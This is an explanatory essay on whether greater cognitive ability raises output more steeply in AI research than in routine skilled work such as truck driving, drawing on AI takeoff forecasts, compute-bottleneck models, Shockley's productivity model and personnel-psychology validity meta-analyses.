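# Cognitive ability and productivity in AI research compared with routine skilled work

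## The claim and how it can be measured

People in the same job differ in how much they get done. Psychologists and economists have long studied how much of that difference comes from cognitive ability, the general capacity reflected in scores on many kinds of mental test. The answer now matters to AI forecasters, because how fast AI advances will depend partly on how much more a very able researcher achieves than an ordinary one. Those researchers include both the people AI companies employ to improve AI systems and, increasingly, the systems themselves.

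The claim is that a given increase in cognitive ability raises output by a much larger percentage in AI research than in routine skilled work, meaning work that takes training but follows known methods, such as driving a truck. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states a version of this fairly explicitly. It says that skill in research and development "scales strongly with cognitive ability", and that a researcher two standard deviations smarter than her average colleague might be vastly more productive, whereas raw intelligence seems a smaller part of many other jobs. Its example of such a job is architecture rather than driving, and the author guesses that the cleverest architects are not many times more productive than average ones. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, similarly argues that ability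 should matter most in complex, difficult and novel work, including AI research, while a crane operator can go no faster than the crane. Both posts argue from plausibility and offer no measurements.

Forecasts tend to assume the research half of the claim. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how much increasingly skilled AI systems would speed up improvements in AI software. It assigns a multiplier of 5 to a system that matches a company's best coder but works faster and in many copies, and 25 to one that matches the best researcher. The next milestone, with a multiplier of 250, is a system that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters list "large human variability" among their premises. They think that even the median and top employees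 of one company differ substantially in how well they choose experiments, and they base this partly on a small survey of staff.

That forecast depends more on the gap between median and top researchers in its later stages than in its early ones. In the survey-based route to the figure of 25, raising every researcher to the level of the best contributes a factor of about 2.5. Most of the rest comes from running the researchers thirty times faster and having thirty times as many of them. Without the ability factor, the figure would be roughly 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 25 to 250 by projecting the returns to better researchers past the human range. If those returns are small, the later stages of the forecast lose most of their support.

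The skill forecasters mostly have in mind is research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the same group, uses the term for setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results, as distinct from writing the code that carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems against human experts, defines it in nearly the same way and provides a unit for one part, experimental taste. A researcher who reaches the same result as an expert with half the experimental compute (computing power for running experiments, counted here as hours on a single chip) has twice the expert's experimental taste. Research taste is not the same thing as cognitive ability, so a forecast that infers better taste from greater intelligence needs separate evidence for that inference.

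### From ability to output

Cognitive ability, which psychologists also call general mental ability or *g*, is the ability "common to virtually all tests of mental abilities", as the intelligence researcher Richard Haier puts it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Richard Haier* episode. Charles Spearman noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes a more practical definition, "the ability to deal with cognitive complexity", in *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*. Knowledge, experience and effort are separate from cognitive ability, though all of them affect how a person works and some of them affect how a person scores on tests.

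Productivity here means the value of what a worker produces in a given time with given tools. For a truck driver, that might be the value of deliveries completed per month, minus the cost of accidents and fuel. An AI researcher's productivity is much harder to measure, and the choice of measure can determine the result of the comparison. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that one seminal result outweighs incompetence at nearly everything else in the job. On that view, researchers should be measured by their best work, whereas a driver's record depends heavily on their worst day. Counting only best results for researchers and average results for drivers would make researchers look more unequal even if the two groups were equally consistent from day to day.

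Once there is a measure of output, three quantities matter:

- Output spread is the standard deviation of workers' output in a job, as a percentage of mean output in that job.
- Validity is the correlation between a test score and later job performance. It runs from 0, where the score has no linear relation to performance, to 1, where it predicts performance perfectly (a negative value would mean that higher scorers do worse).
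- Slope is the expected percentage change in output for one standard deviation more cognitive ability.

The claim is about slope, and the other two determine it:

slope = validity × output spread

If a straight line is fitted to output against ability and the validity is *r*, a worker one standard deviation above average in ability should on average be *r* standard deviations above average in output. Multiplying *r* by the standard deviation of output, in percent, gives the percentage gain.

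As an invented example, suppose validity is 0.4 for both truck drivers and AI researchers. Output spread is 15% among drivers, because roads, speed limits and loading times keep their pace similar, and 100% among researchers. Ability then predicts relative standing equally well in the two jobs, but the slope is 6% for drivers and 40% for researchers, almost seven times as steep. If validity in research were only 0.05, with the same output spread, the slope would be 5%, slightly below the drivers'. The familiar observation that some researchers achieve ten times what others do therefore cannot establish the claim, because it is evidence of output spread and not of validity.

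A straight line is a poor fit when a few people produce most of the output, as may well be true in research. Analysts then often use the logarithm of output, which in effect assumes that output follows a lognormal distribution. This distribution has a long upper tail and arises when many independent factors multiply. If ability correlates at 0.4 with the logarithm of output, and one standard deviation on the log scale multiplies output by 2.7, the researcher ranked first in a thousand by output produces about 22 times as much as the median. But that researcher is on average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which multiplies output by about 1.6. The rest of the 22-fold difference comes from other causes, including experience, persistence, collaborators and luck.

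Which of these numbers a forecaster needs depends on the starting assumption. A forecaster who assumes an AI system that matches the best researcher in every respect needs the gap in output, whatever its cause, minus the part due to luck, which nobody can copy. A forecaster who assumes a system that is more intelligent in general, and infers that it will do better research, needs the slope, which can be far smaller.

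### Range restriction

AI companies hire people from a narrow range of ability, which weakens the correlation between ability and productivity among their employees and makes ability look less important than it is. This effect is called range restriction.

In a hypothetical large pool of applicants, test scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If all the applicants were put to work, their output would average 100 units with a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between score and output would be 0.5. A score 15 points higher would therefore add an average of 20 units of output. Suppose a company hires only people scoring close to 130, so that the standard deviation of scores among its staff is 6 points, which corresponds to 8 units of output. The other causes of output vary as much as before, with a standard deviation of about 35 units. Inside the company, the correlation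 therefore drops to about 0.22, and ability explains only 5% of the variation in output, down from 25%.

But each point of score still adds as much output as it did in the applicant pool. The company's staff differ little in ability, so an analyst who saw only them might wrongly conclude that ability hardly matters there. The slope also falls, from 20% to about 6%, because a standard deviation within the company is a much smaller difference in ability and mean output is higher. A slope can therefore be interpreted only if we know which group's standard deviation it uses.

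Hiring on other qualities can lower the correlation inside a company further. If the company accepts candidates with modest scores only when they have outstanding records, the lower scorers on its staff will be unusually strong in other ways. Employers of drivers probably select less narrowly on ability than AI companies do, which would bias a comparison of raw correlations from the two jobs against the claim. Statistical corrections exist, but they need a good estimate of how much wider the range of ability was before selection, and a bad estimate can inflate the result.

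### Three comparisons

Much of the disagreement about returns to ability comes from people comparing different groups. Among people already in the job, the question is how much more the most able researchers at an AI company achieve than the median one. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative post from an AI safety organisation, describes these returns as heavy-tailed, with the best research scientist at a company much better than the median at getting progress out of experiments. To illustrate what this gap might look like, the author imagines a field of two million people in which the median company employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the field's average and the best few are 4.5 above it. The author admits to estimating standard deviations within a field from tests taken by the general population, such as the SAT, and range restriction makes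 it risky to mix these scales.

The contrast between the two jobs is greatest when the comparison covers the whole population. Most adults can learn to drive, but far fewer could learn to devise a better training algorithm, so most people's research output would be near zero. In this form the claim is easy to believe, and it is mostly about who can enter the job at all. It is relevant to AI systems that are still too weak to do research, but it does not establish whether extra ability further raises productivity among people who already do research.

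No human data exist for ability beyond that of the best human, so forecasters extrapolate. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI system at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better than top humans through choice of experiments alone, partly because they see no sharp flattening of returns at the top of the human range. The Redwood post is more cautious. It accepts that steep returns among humans are a reason to expect the returns to continue for a while, but considers it plausible that they diminish sharply only a little beyond the human range. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, has conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. There is now some direct evidence from AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best system they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental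 compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each of a set of research tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result puts one system ahead of a small group of experts on tasks with quick feedback, but does not show how much more a further increase in ability would bring.

### Ability, skill and the progress of a field

Large differences in performance need not come from differences in general cognitive ability. *The range of human intelligence*, a review by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, collects cases in which some people perform many times better than others in the same field. According to the review, the cause is unclear and could be general cognitive ability, learning, non-cognitive skills, or several narrower abilities that barely correlate with one another.

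Research taste shows why it is hard to separate the effects of ability and experience. A researcher who has watched five hundred training runs fail will have a sense of what goes wrong that a cleverer newcomer lacks. If taste comes mostly from that experience, output could vary hugely among AI researchers while rising only modestly with cognitive ability. An abler person might also learn more from the same five hundred runs. Separating these effects requires ability scores from before the researchers began their training, or comparisons between people with equal experience. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of what researchers do depends on more than abstract reasoning, including coordinating with others and seeing long projects through. Their argument is another reason to expect ability scores to predict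 research performance less well than the reputation of research suggests.

A person's output also differs from the progress of a field. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI coders make writing code about a hundred times faster, but research as a whole speeds up only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and someone still has to decide what to run next. In the economist Benjamin Jones's more general model, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain to a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

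Bottlenecks can make ability matter more. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of the ten and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers adds little because they get much the same two insights, so a modest edge in research taste is hard to replace with more people. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that when compute is the constraint, an AI system doing research is not worth running unless its ideas are better than the best human's. On the other hand, a scientist's record can overstate their effect on the field. Someone who publishes a discovery a month before a rival would have made it gets credit for the discovery but has moved the field forward by only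 a month.

### What would count as evidence

These findings would support the claim:

- After correction for range restriction, and with ability on the same scale for both jobs, the slope is clearly larger in AI research than in driving.
- Among people who took ability tests when young, before any research training, later research output keeps rising with the score right to the top of the range.
- When people have equal experience and equal resources, the abler ones pull further ahead on open-ended research problems than on tasks with a known method.
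- A field slows down for years after it loses a leading researcher, and others of ordinary ability do not make up the difference. This bears on progress more than on ability, but forecasts need both.

And these would count against it:

- Researchers' output varies widely, but ability explains very little of the variation even after correction.
- Output stops rising with ability above some level that most working researchers have already reached.
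- Experience, colleagues or access to compute account for most of the gap between median and top researchers.
- Drivers turn out to have a slope close to that of researchers once accidents and other costly errors enter the measure of output.

Very high pay for top AI researchers would fit either list. Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers explains how a small edge in quality can produce a very large gap in pay, so a 100-fold gap in pay may not reflect a 100-fold gap in quality. If it did, simulating a top researcher might speed up research far more than simulating an average one.

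## Arguments from theory for and against the claim

If ability raises output by a larger percentage in research than in driving, something about research must magnify differences between people. Theorists have proposed several explanations. Most of them explain why researchers' output varies so widely, but attributing that variation to cognitive ability requires a further assumption.

### Abilities that multiply

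In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley reported that some individuals produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others, judging by their publications. To explain the difference, he suggested that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists his eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, deciding to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal requires.

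Each researcher has some probability of clearing each hurdle. If the hurdles are independent, the rate of publishing is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities. Someone 50% better than average at every hurdle therefore publishes about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher, and someone 25% better publishes about 6 times as much. Multiplying independent factors also produces the lognormal distribution that Shockley thought he saw in the data. For the same reason, a researcher who almost never finishes writing anything up will publish little, however good their ideas are.

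Shockley's model offers an explanation for the spread in researchers' output. How much output rises with cognitive ability depends on how many of the model's eight factors improve with ability. Suppose that one standard deviation more ability makes a researcher 10% better at each factor it affects. Because the factors multiply, output more than doubles if ability affects all eight, but rises by 33% if it affects only the choice of problem, the recognition of results and the writing. Shockley's last two factors depend more on determination than on intellect, and according to the Dynamic Ecology post, dealing well with rejection may be a quarter of being a productive scientist.

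Correlations between the hurdles weaken the effect further. A paper with an important result is easier to write and more likely to pass review, so clearing one hurdle makes clearing the next more likely. In the extreme case, every paper clears all eight hurdles or fails at the first, and a researcher who is 50% better than another at each hurdle publishes only 50% more. The actual ratio of their output in a given field is presumably between 1.5 and 26.

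Researchers can also divide the hurdles among themselves, as several commenters on the post point out. Suppose two researchers are each 50% better than average at a different four of the eight hurdles and average at the rest. Alone, each publishes about five times as much as the average researcher. If they work together and each handles the hurdles they are good at, their joint papers succeed as often as those of someone who is 50% better at all eight. This seems to me the most damaging objection to using Shockley's model for AI companies, which mostly do research in teams, because a well-assembled team needs few people who are good at everything.

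Other commenters suggest that cumulative advantage could produce the same skewed distribution without any differences in ability, because early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success. The shape of the distribution alone cannot rule this out.

### Problems that only some people can solve

Shockley counted papers without weighting them by difficulty. Another argument for a steep slope is that people below a certain level of ability may never solve some problems, however many of them try and however long they spend. If so, a company cannot replace one very able researcher with ten ordinary ones.

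Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give this idea a mathematical form. They developed it to describe AI agents that improve algorithms without human help. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, but agents can reach only a fraction λ of them, the low ones. Both humans and agents find apples at a rate proportional to the number still unpicked within their reach. If *h* and *a* are the amounts of human and agent effort, each multiplied by the rate at which that effort finds apples, the share of apples left on the tree is

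λe^(−*h*−*a*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*h*)

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and no humans are picking. One unit of agent effort picks 38% of all the apples, two units pick 52%, and four units pick 59%. More effort can't raise the share above 60%, but if agents could reach 80% of the apples, four units would pick 79%. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one human while "two agents are not as good as two humans".

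Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to human researchers of equal quality. If they search independently and each finds a fixed fraction of the remaining ideas, the value of an additional researcher falls exponentially. When the first finds 30% of the ideas within reach, the second adds 21% and the third about 15%, because more of what they find has already been found by their colleagues. A researcher with greater reach can work on ideas that nobody else has touched. The model therefore limits the value of having more researchers more than the value of having better ones.

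However, the argument supports a steep slope only if ability extends a researcher's reach. A cleverer researcher who finds the same ideas twice as fast is equivalent to two ordinary researchers, and runs into the same diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty give all humans the same reach, so their model contains no differences in reach between people. They also acknowledge that real researchers can direct their search, which would make additional people more useful than the model implies.

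Some improvements in AI look deeper than others. Cunningham and Shetty describe a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. One entry, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Another entry lowered a numerical setting from 30 to 15. Fewer people could probably have invented Muon than changed the setting, but this doesn't show that people below a certain level of ability could never have invented it. If an ordinary researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem in a year, a hundred working independently have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it, so more researchers can make up for lower individual ability. It is hard to tell whether people have a 1% chance or no chance by watching them fail.

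Even if a problem requires a minimum level of ability, output rises steeply with ability only near that minimum. If everyone at an AI company is already above it, extra ability adds nothing on that problem. For output to keep rising with ability, there must be many valuable problems just beyond the reach of the people now working on them. Cunningham and Shetty find a similar condition for AI agents that improve their own successors. The process sustains itself only if there are enough improvements to find near the agents' current level of ability. They guess that the density of such improvements differs between parts of AI research. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, feedback is slow and many improvements may need deep thought. Better prompting is easier to find by trial and error. Output could therefore rise steeply with ability in some parts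 of the field and only slightly in others.

The quality that gets someone past a threshold may also be something other than intelligence. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* cites the mathematician Richard Hamming's view that groundbreaking research depends on courage and aesthetic vision rather than raw intelligence.

Economists who model AI progress disagree about whether to include thresholds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) leave them out of one calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, although Cunningham also co-wrote the apple-picking model. They calculate the effective amount of AI labour by multiplying the number of AI researchers running by a factor for their capability, so enough copies of a weak system always match a strong one. Using older estimates, they calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores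 on many tests, is worth roughly 16–35% more copies. This figure is a loose guide because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the two approaches. In its model, better technology gets more AI research input out of each chip and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so extra input on tasks that AI can already do is a poor substitute for the ability to do the rest. Forecasters who leave out the second effect will tend to overestimate what large numbers of mediocre AI researchers can achieve.

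### Choosing experiments

Good judgement might be unusually valuable when compute for experiments is scarce, because a company cannot run more experiments by hiring more people and can only learn more from each one.

In Epoch AI's example, a superstar gets three insights from ten experiments and a very good researcher gets two, so the superstar learns 50% more from the same hardware. To learn as much with the very good researcher, the company would need to run fifteen experiments, which would take 50% more compute and could be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its products.

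Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how researchers can replace compute with thought, either by designing and selecting experiments more carefully or by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, the same compute can run a thousand times as many. Small tests aren't always reliable, so a researcher who can tell which results will hold up at full scale saves the company a great deal of compute. Hiring more researchers without that judgement would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

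The superstar in the example is irreplaceable only if the very good researchers all learn the same two things. If two of them have only one insight in common, together they have three and match the superstar. If each independently learns from a random two of the ten experiments, they average 3.6 insights between them, more than the superstar. Epoch AI accepts that researchers are somewhat diverse and can coordinate. The case for quality over numbers therefore depends on similar people missing the same things, which is plausible for researchers with the same training, but no one has measured it here.

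The value of judgement also depends on how much compute a person controls. A researcher who directs 1% of a company's experiments and learns 50% more from them raises the total the company learns by 0.5%. A research director with the same judgement who chooses all the experiments raises it by 50%. The difference in their output would reflect their positions, not their abilities. Epoch AI invented the numbers three and two for illustration and did not link them to any difference in cognitive ability, so the example cannot show how much productivity rises with ability.

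### Compute and other bottlenecks

The shortage of compute is also the main argument against the view that productivity in AI research rises steeply with cognitive ability. When an experiment takes a month to run, even a brilliant researcher must wait a month for the result. If the chips are already fully in use, thinking of ideas faster only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers' work can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this using 27 yearly observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if compute and researchers can readily replace each other and below 1 if a shortage of either holds back research.

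Two reasonable versions of the model gave opposite answers. With research compute measured in the ordinary way, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, so researchers could replace compute fairly easily. The other version counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, which become more expensive to test as they grow. Its estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

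The data are too weak to choose between these. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two figures may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu also treated all researchers as equally good, which matters more for the claim about ability. Even a firm answer from this method would only show how well more researchers can replace compute, which could be quite different from how well better researchers can.

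Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats bottlenecks more generally. Research consists of many tasks, and its rate of progress is a kind of average of their outputs that gives more weight to the weakest tasks. Jones uses a bottleneck strength that makes this the harmonic mean in most of his examples. If two equally important tasks start with an output of 1 and one of them improves without limit, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found bottlenecks in every field and a bottleneck strength close to this in the median field.

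Jones finds limited "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase borrowed from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If machines accounted for a third of research spending and became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. If AI did just half of those tasks, and the other half still needed things like microscopes and particle accelerators, the factor would be 1.44. For small improvements, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of spending.

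Jones wrote about machine intelligence, but the same formula works for people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If every researcher at a company became 40% more productive, and salaries were a third of research spending, the formula would give about 11% faster progress. Greater cognitive ability can therefore raise individual researchers' productivity much more than it raises the company's rate of progress.

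Jones gives one reason to doubt that the model settles the matter for AI research. Jones accepts that superhuman intelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all tasks are cognitive, such as pure mathematics or software design. In the model, AI with unlimited productivity speeds up progress at most fourfold if it replaces humans in a quarter of research tasks, but up to 225-fold if it replaces them in 90%. AI research resembles software design in some ways and experimental science in others, and which it resembles more depends on how scarce compute is.

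The other reason is that the model assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas an able researcher may find a way to avoid a task altogether, for example by replacing a large experiment with a small one. The amount a company learns is the number of experiments it runs multiplied by what it learns from each. A compute shortage limits the number of experiments, which reduces the value of having more or faster researchers but leaves plenty of scope for researchers who learn more per experiment. So I think the compute argument is strong against returns to speed and much weaker against returns to research taste. Whether greater cognitive ability brings better taste is still an open question.

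### Limits on output in driving

A truck driver faces similar bottlenecks, and ability affects even less of the job. In a hypothetical ten-hour shift, the driver might spend eight hours on the road at a pace set by traffic, speed limits and the truck, and another hour waiting for warehouse staff to load. The driver controls only the speed of the remaining hour's work, which is planning routes, manoeuvring and paperwork. Someone twice as fast at all of these would save half an hour and make about 5% more deliveries.

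Shockley's multiplication produces large differences only where ordinary workers often fail. It could apply to driving, because a delivery has to set off on time, avoid damage and reach the right address, but competent drivers nearly always succeed at all three. If they succeed at each 99% of the time, a perfect driver completes only 3% more deliveries. In Shockley's example, by contrast, the average researcher must fail at each hurdle at least a third of the time, since nobody can be 50% better than someone who succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

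Counting deliveries leaves out crashes, which are rare but can cost far more than a lost delivery. If a driver produces $100,000 of value a year before crash costs, and has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a crash costing $200,000, the expected cost is $4,000 a year. A driver with half the risk is then worth only about 2% more. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 million, the expected cost of crashes rises to $24,000, and halving both risks makes a driver worth about 16% more. In this invented case, halving the risks adds three times as much value as being twice as fast at everything the driver controls.

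Including crashes could therefore make the slope in driving much steeper than delivery times suggest, but the gain from avoiding crashes is limited. In the example, a driver who never crashes has a net output about a third above the average driver's. The losses have no such limit, and a driver with five times the average risk would cost more than they produced. Differences in ability could therefore matter a good deal between dangerous and ordinary drivers but very little between good and excellent ones. This assumes that cognitive ability affects the risk of crashing, though tiredness, temperament and experience might matter more.

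## Ability tests and performance across jobs

Psychologists have compared workers' test scores with their job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century, in jobs ranging from unskilled factory work to management. Their findings are the most direct evidence on whether cognitive ability matters more in complex work. The psychologists compare jobs mainly by complexity, meaning how much information the worker must process.

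### How a validity study works

In the usual study, called a concurrent study, a psychologist gives an ability test to people who already do a job, asks their supervisors to rate their work, and calculates the correlation between scores and ratings. In a predictive study, the psychologist tests applicants and later checks how well those who were hired perform.

A single study is rarely informative because the samples are small. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) cites an average of 68 workers per study. In the paper's example, if job interview scores correlated at 0.11 with performance in every workplace, about one study of that size in six would find a negative correlation. Someone who took each result at face value would conclude that interviews work in some firms and not in others. Psychologists therefore combine hundreds of studies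 in a meta-analysis, so that most of the chance errors cancel out.

Averaging across studies can't remove errors that push every result in the same direction, such as those caused by unreliable supervisor ratings. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6, which is called the reliability of the ratings. Random error in the ratings weakens their correlation with ability. Meta-analysts correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28/√0.60, or 0.36.

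Range restriction also lowers the correlation. To correct for it, meta-analysts need to know how much more widely ability varies among applicants than among the workers in the study. If *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the workers', an observed correlation *r* becomes

*Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

If *U* is 1.5, the correlation rises from 0.36 to about 0.5. This correction adds almost twice as much as the one for rating error, but it is much less certain because most studies don't report how widely ability varied among the applicants, so analysts have to estimate *U* from other data.

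### Validity in simple and complex jobs

The US Employment Service spent decades testing workers with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests. John Hunter analysed 515 of the Service's validity studies, covering more than 32,000 workers, and sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives his corrected validities as 0.23 for completely unskilled jobs, 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity (62% of all American jobs), 0.56 for complex technical jobs, and 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs.

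Hunter found a similar pattern when he reanalysed thousands of older studies that the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli had collected. Validity was 0.53 for managers, 0.46 for trades and crafts workers, and 0.37 for basic industrial workers. One exception was sales, where validity was highest, at 0.61.

In the Employment Service data, validity rises more slowly at higher levels of job complexity. It increases by 0.17 from unskilled to semi-skilled work, but by only 0.02 from complex technical jobs to professional and managerial ones. Even if AI research is more complex than any job in the data, there is little reason to expect a validity much above 0.58.

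Ability also matters in simple jobs. Psychomotor ability, which is skill in controlling and coordinating movement, predicts performance better as jobs get simpler. When Hunter combined it with cognitive ability, the correlation with performance varied only between 0.49 and 0.59 across the five levels of job complexity.

Cognitive ability also predicts success in job training about equally well in every family of jobs, with a validity of around 0.55. The difference in validity between simple and complex jobs appears only once people are doing the work. Perhaps workers in simple jobs soon learn everything they need, while those in complex jobs keep meeting problems they weren't trained for. AI research would then count as highly complex work, since its methods change from year to year.

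### From validity to slope

To turn these validities into slopes, we also need the output spread at each level of complexity.

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated how much output varies between workers, using studies that had counted or measured what individuals produced. The spread was about 19% of mean output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity ones, and 48% in high-complexity ones. In their literature review *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd give mail carriers, cooks and physicians as examples of the three levels.

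Hunter and colleagues adjusted the raw figures in both directions. A worker's output in one week depends partly on luck, so weekly counts make workers look more unequal than they are over a year. If the raw spread were 24% and the reliability of the counts 0.64, for example, the lasting spread would be 24% × √0.64, or about 19%. Range restriction makes the spread look smaller, because employers turn away some of the people who would have produced least.

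The slope of output on ability is validity multiplied by output spread. One standard deviation more ability goes with about 4% more output in unskilled jobs, 8% in semi-skilled jobs, 16% in jobs of medium complexity, and 27–28% in the most complex jobs. The slope for professional and managerial work is 3.7 times that for semi-skilled work. Most of this difference comes from output spread, which is 2.5 times as large in professional and managerial jobs, while validity is 1.45 times as high.

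These figures support the direction of the claim, but they are modest compared with some versions of it. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that a researcher two standard deviations smarter than her colleagues might be vastly more productive. If each standard deviation adds 28% to output, she would produce 56% more than they do, or 64% more if the gains compound.

Output could rise more steeply with ability in research than in the average professional job if output varies more among researchers. Hunter and colleagues found that output varied considerably more in sales than in other work, so job complexity is not the only source of unequal output. One large deal can be worth hundreds of small ones, and the value of research results may be similarly uneven.

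However, a larger spread in output doesn't always mean a steeper slope. Suppose validity is 0.31 and output spread is 48%, so the slope, their product, is 15%. If luck then widens the spread to 100% without changing what ability contributes, validity falls to 0.15 and the slope is still 15%. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a validity from professional jobs in general by the much larger spread of research output.

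### The dispute over the corrections

For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, Hunter's figure for medium-complexity jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, because they concluded that Hunter and others had corrected far too much for range restriction. They acknowledge having used and taught the same methods themselves. In *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Sackett calls the revision a "course correction" for the field.

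The argument depends on how the workers in these studies got their jobs. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on an ability test, the standard deviation of scores among the new staff is 60% of that among the applicants, so *U* is 1.67. But in most validity studies, the employer had hired people on some other basis, such as an interview, and the psychologist tested them later. Hiring by interview narrows the range of ability only to the extent that able people do well in interviews.

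The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between ability tests and other hiring methods were about 0.5. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by a method that correlates at 0.5 with ability, the standard deviation of ability among those hired is about 92% of that among all applicants. *U* is then 1.09, and correcting for the narrower range raises a correlation of 0.36 only to 0.39.

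Hunter did not know the range of ability among applicants for each job. He pooled the workers from all the jobs and used their range for every job's applicants, which gave a *U* of 1.5. Sackett and colleagues calculate that employers could have narrowed the range that much only with hiring methods that correlated at 0.8 or more with the test, a correlation they find implausible.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for range restriction, kept the one for rating error, and averaged four sets of studies. The 515 older Employment Service studies gave a validity of 0.32, and 264 newer ones gave 0.27. A set of 93 European studies gave 0.40, and a set of 12 British ones gave 0.28. The mean, weighted by sample size, is 0.31. Even the largest correction for range restriction they consider plausible raises it only to 0.34.

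*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and reports a still lower validity of 0.22.

Other psychologists have defended the older corrections. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics responding to a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), argue that most of the revised validities are in effect the old ones without correction for range restriction. Critics also argue in one reply that the new average makes no allowance for job complexity, whereas Hunter's 0.51 was for medium-complexity jobs alone. Job complexity explains only a little of the difference between the two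 figures, since the observed correlation in the older Employment Service studies was 0.28 in medium-complexity jobs and 0.25 across all jobs.

Sackett and colleagues argue convincingly that 1.5 is too high for the applicants a typical employer sees, but their case for making no correction is weaker. Many employers use several selection steps, which together may select for ability more strongly than any one of them. People also sort themselves by ability before they apply, because many jobs require qualifications that are hard to get.

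The best correction for hiring may not be the best one for comparing jobs. Employers need to know how well a test separates the people who apply, whereas comparing researchers with drivers requires a single scale of ability, which the range among workers in all jobs provides. Hunter's correction may therefore overstate a test's validity for employers and still give a reasonable slope per standard deviation of ability in the whole workforce. This use of his figures assumes that the relation between ability and output stays the same for people well outside the range that each job normally employs.

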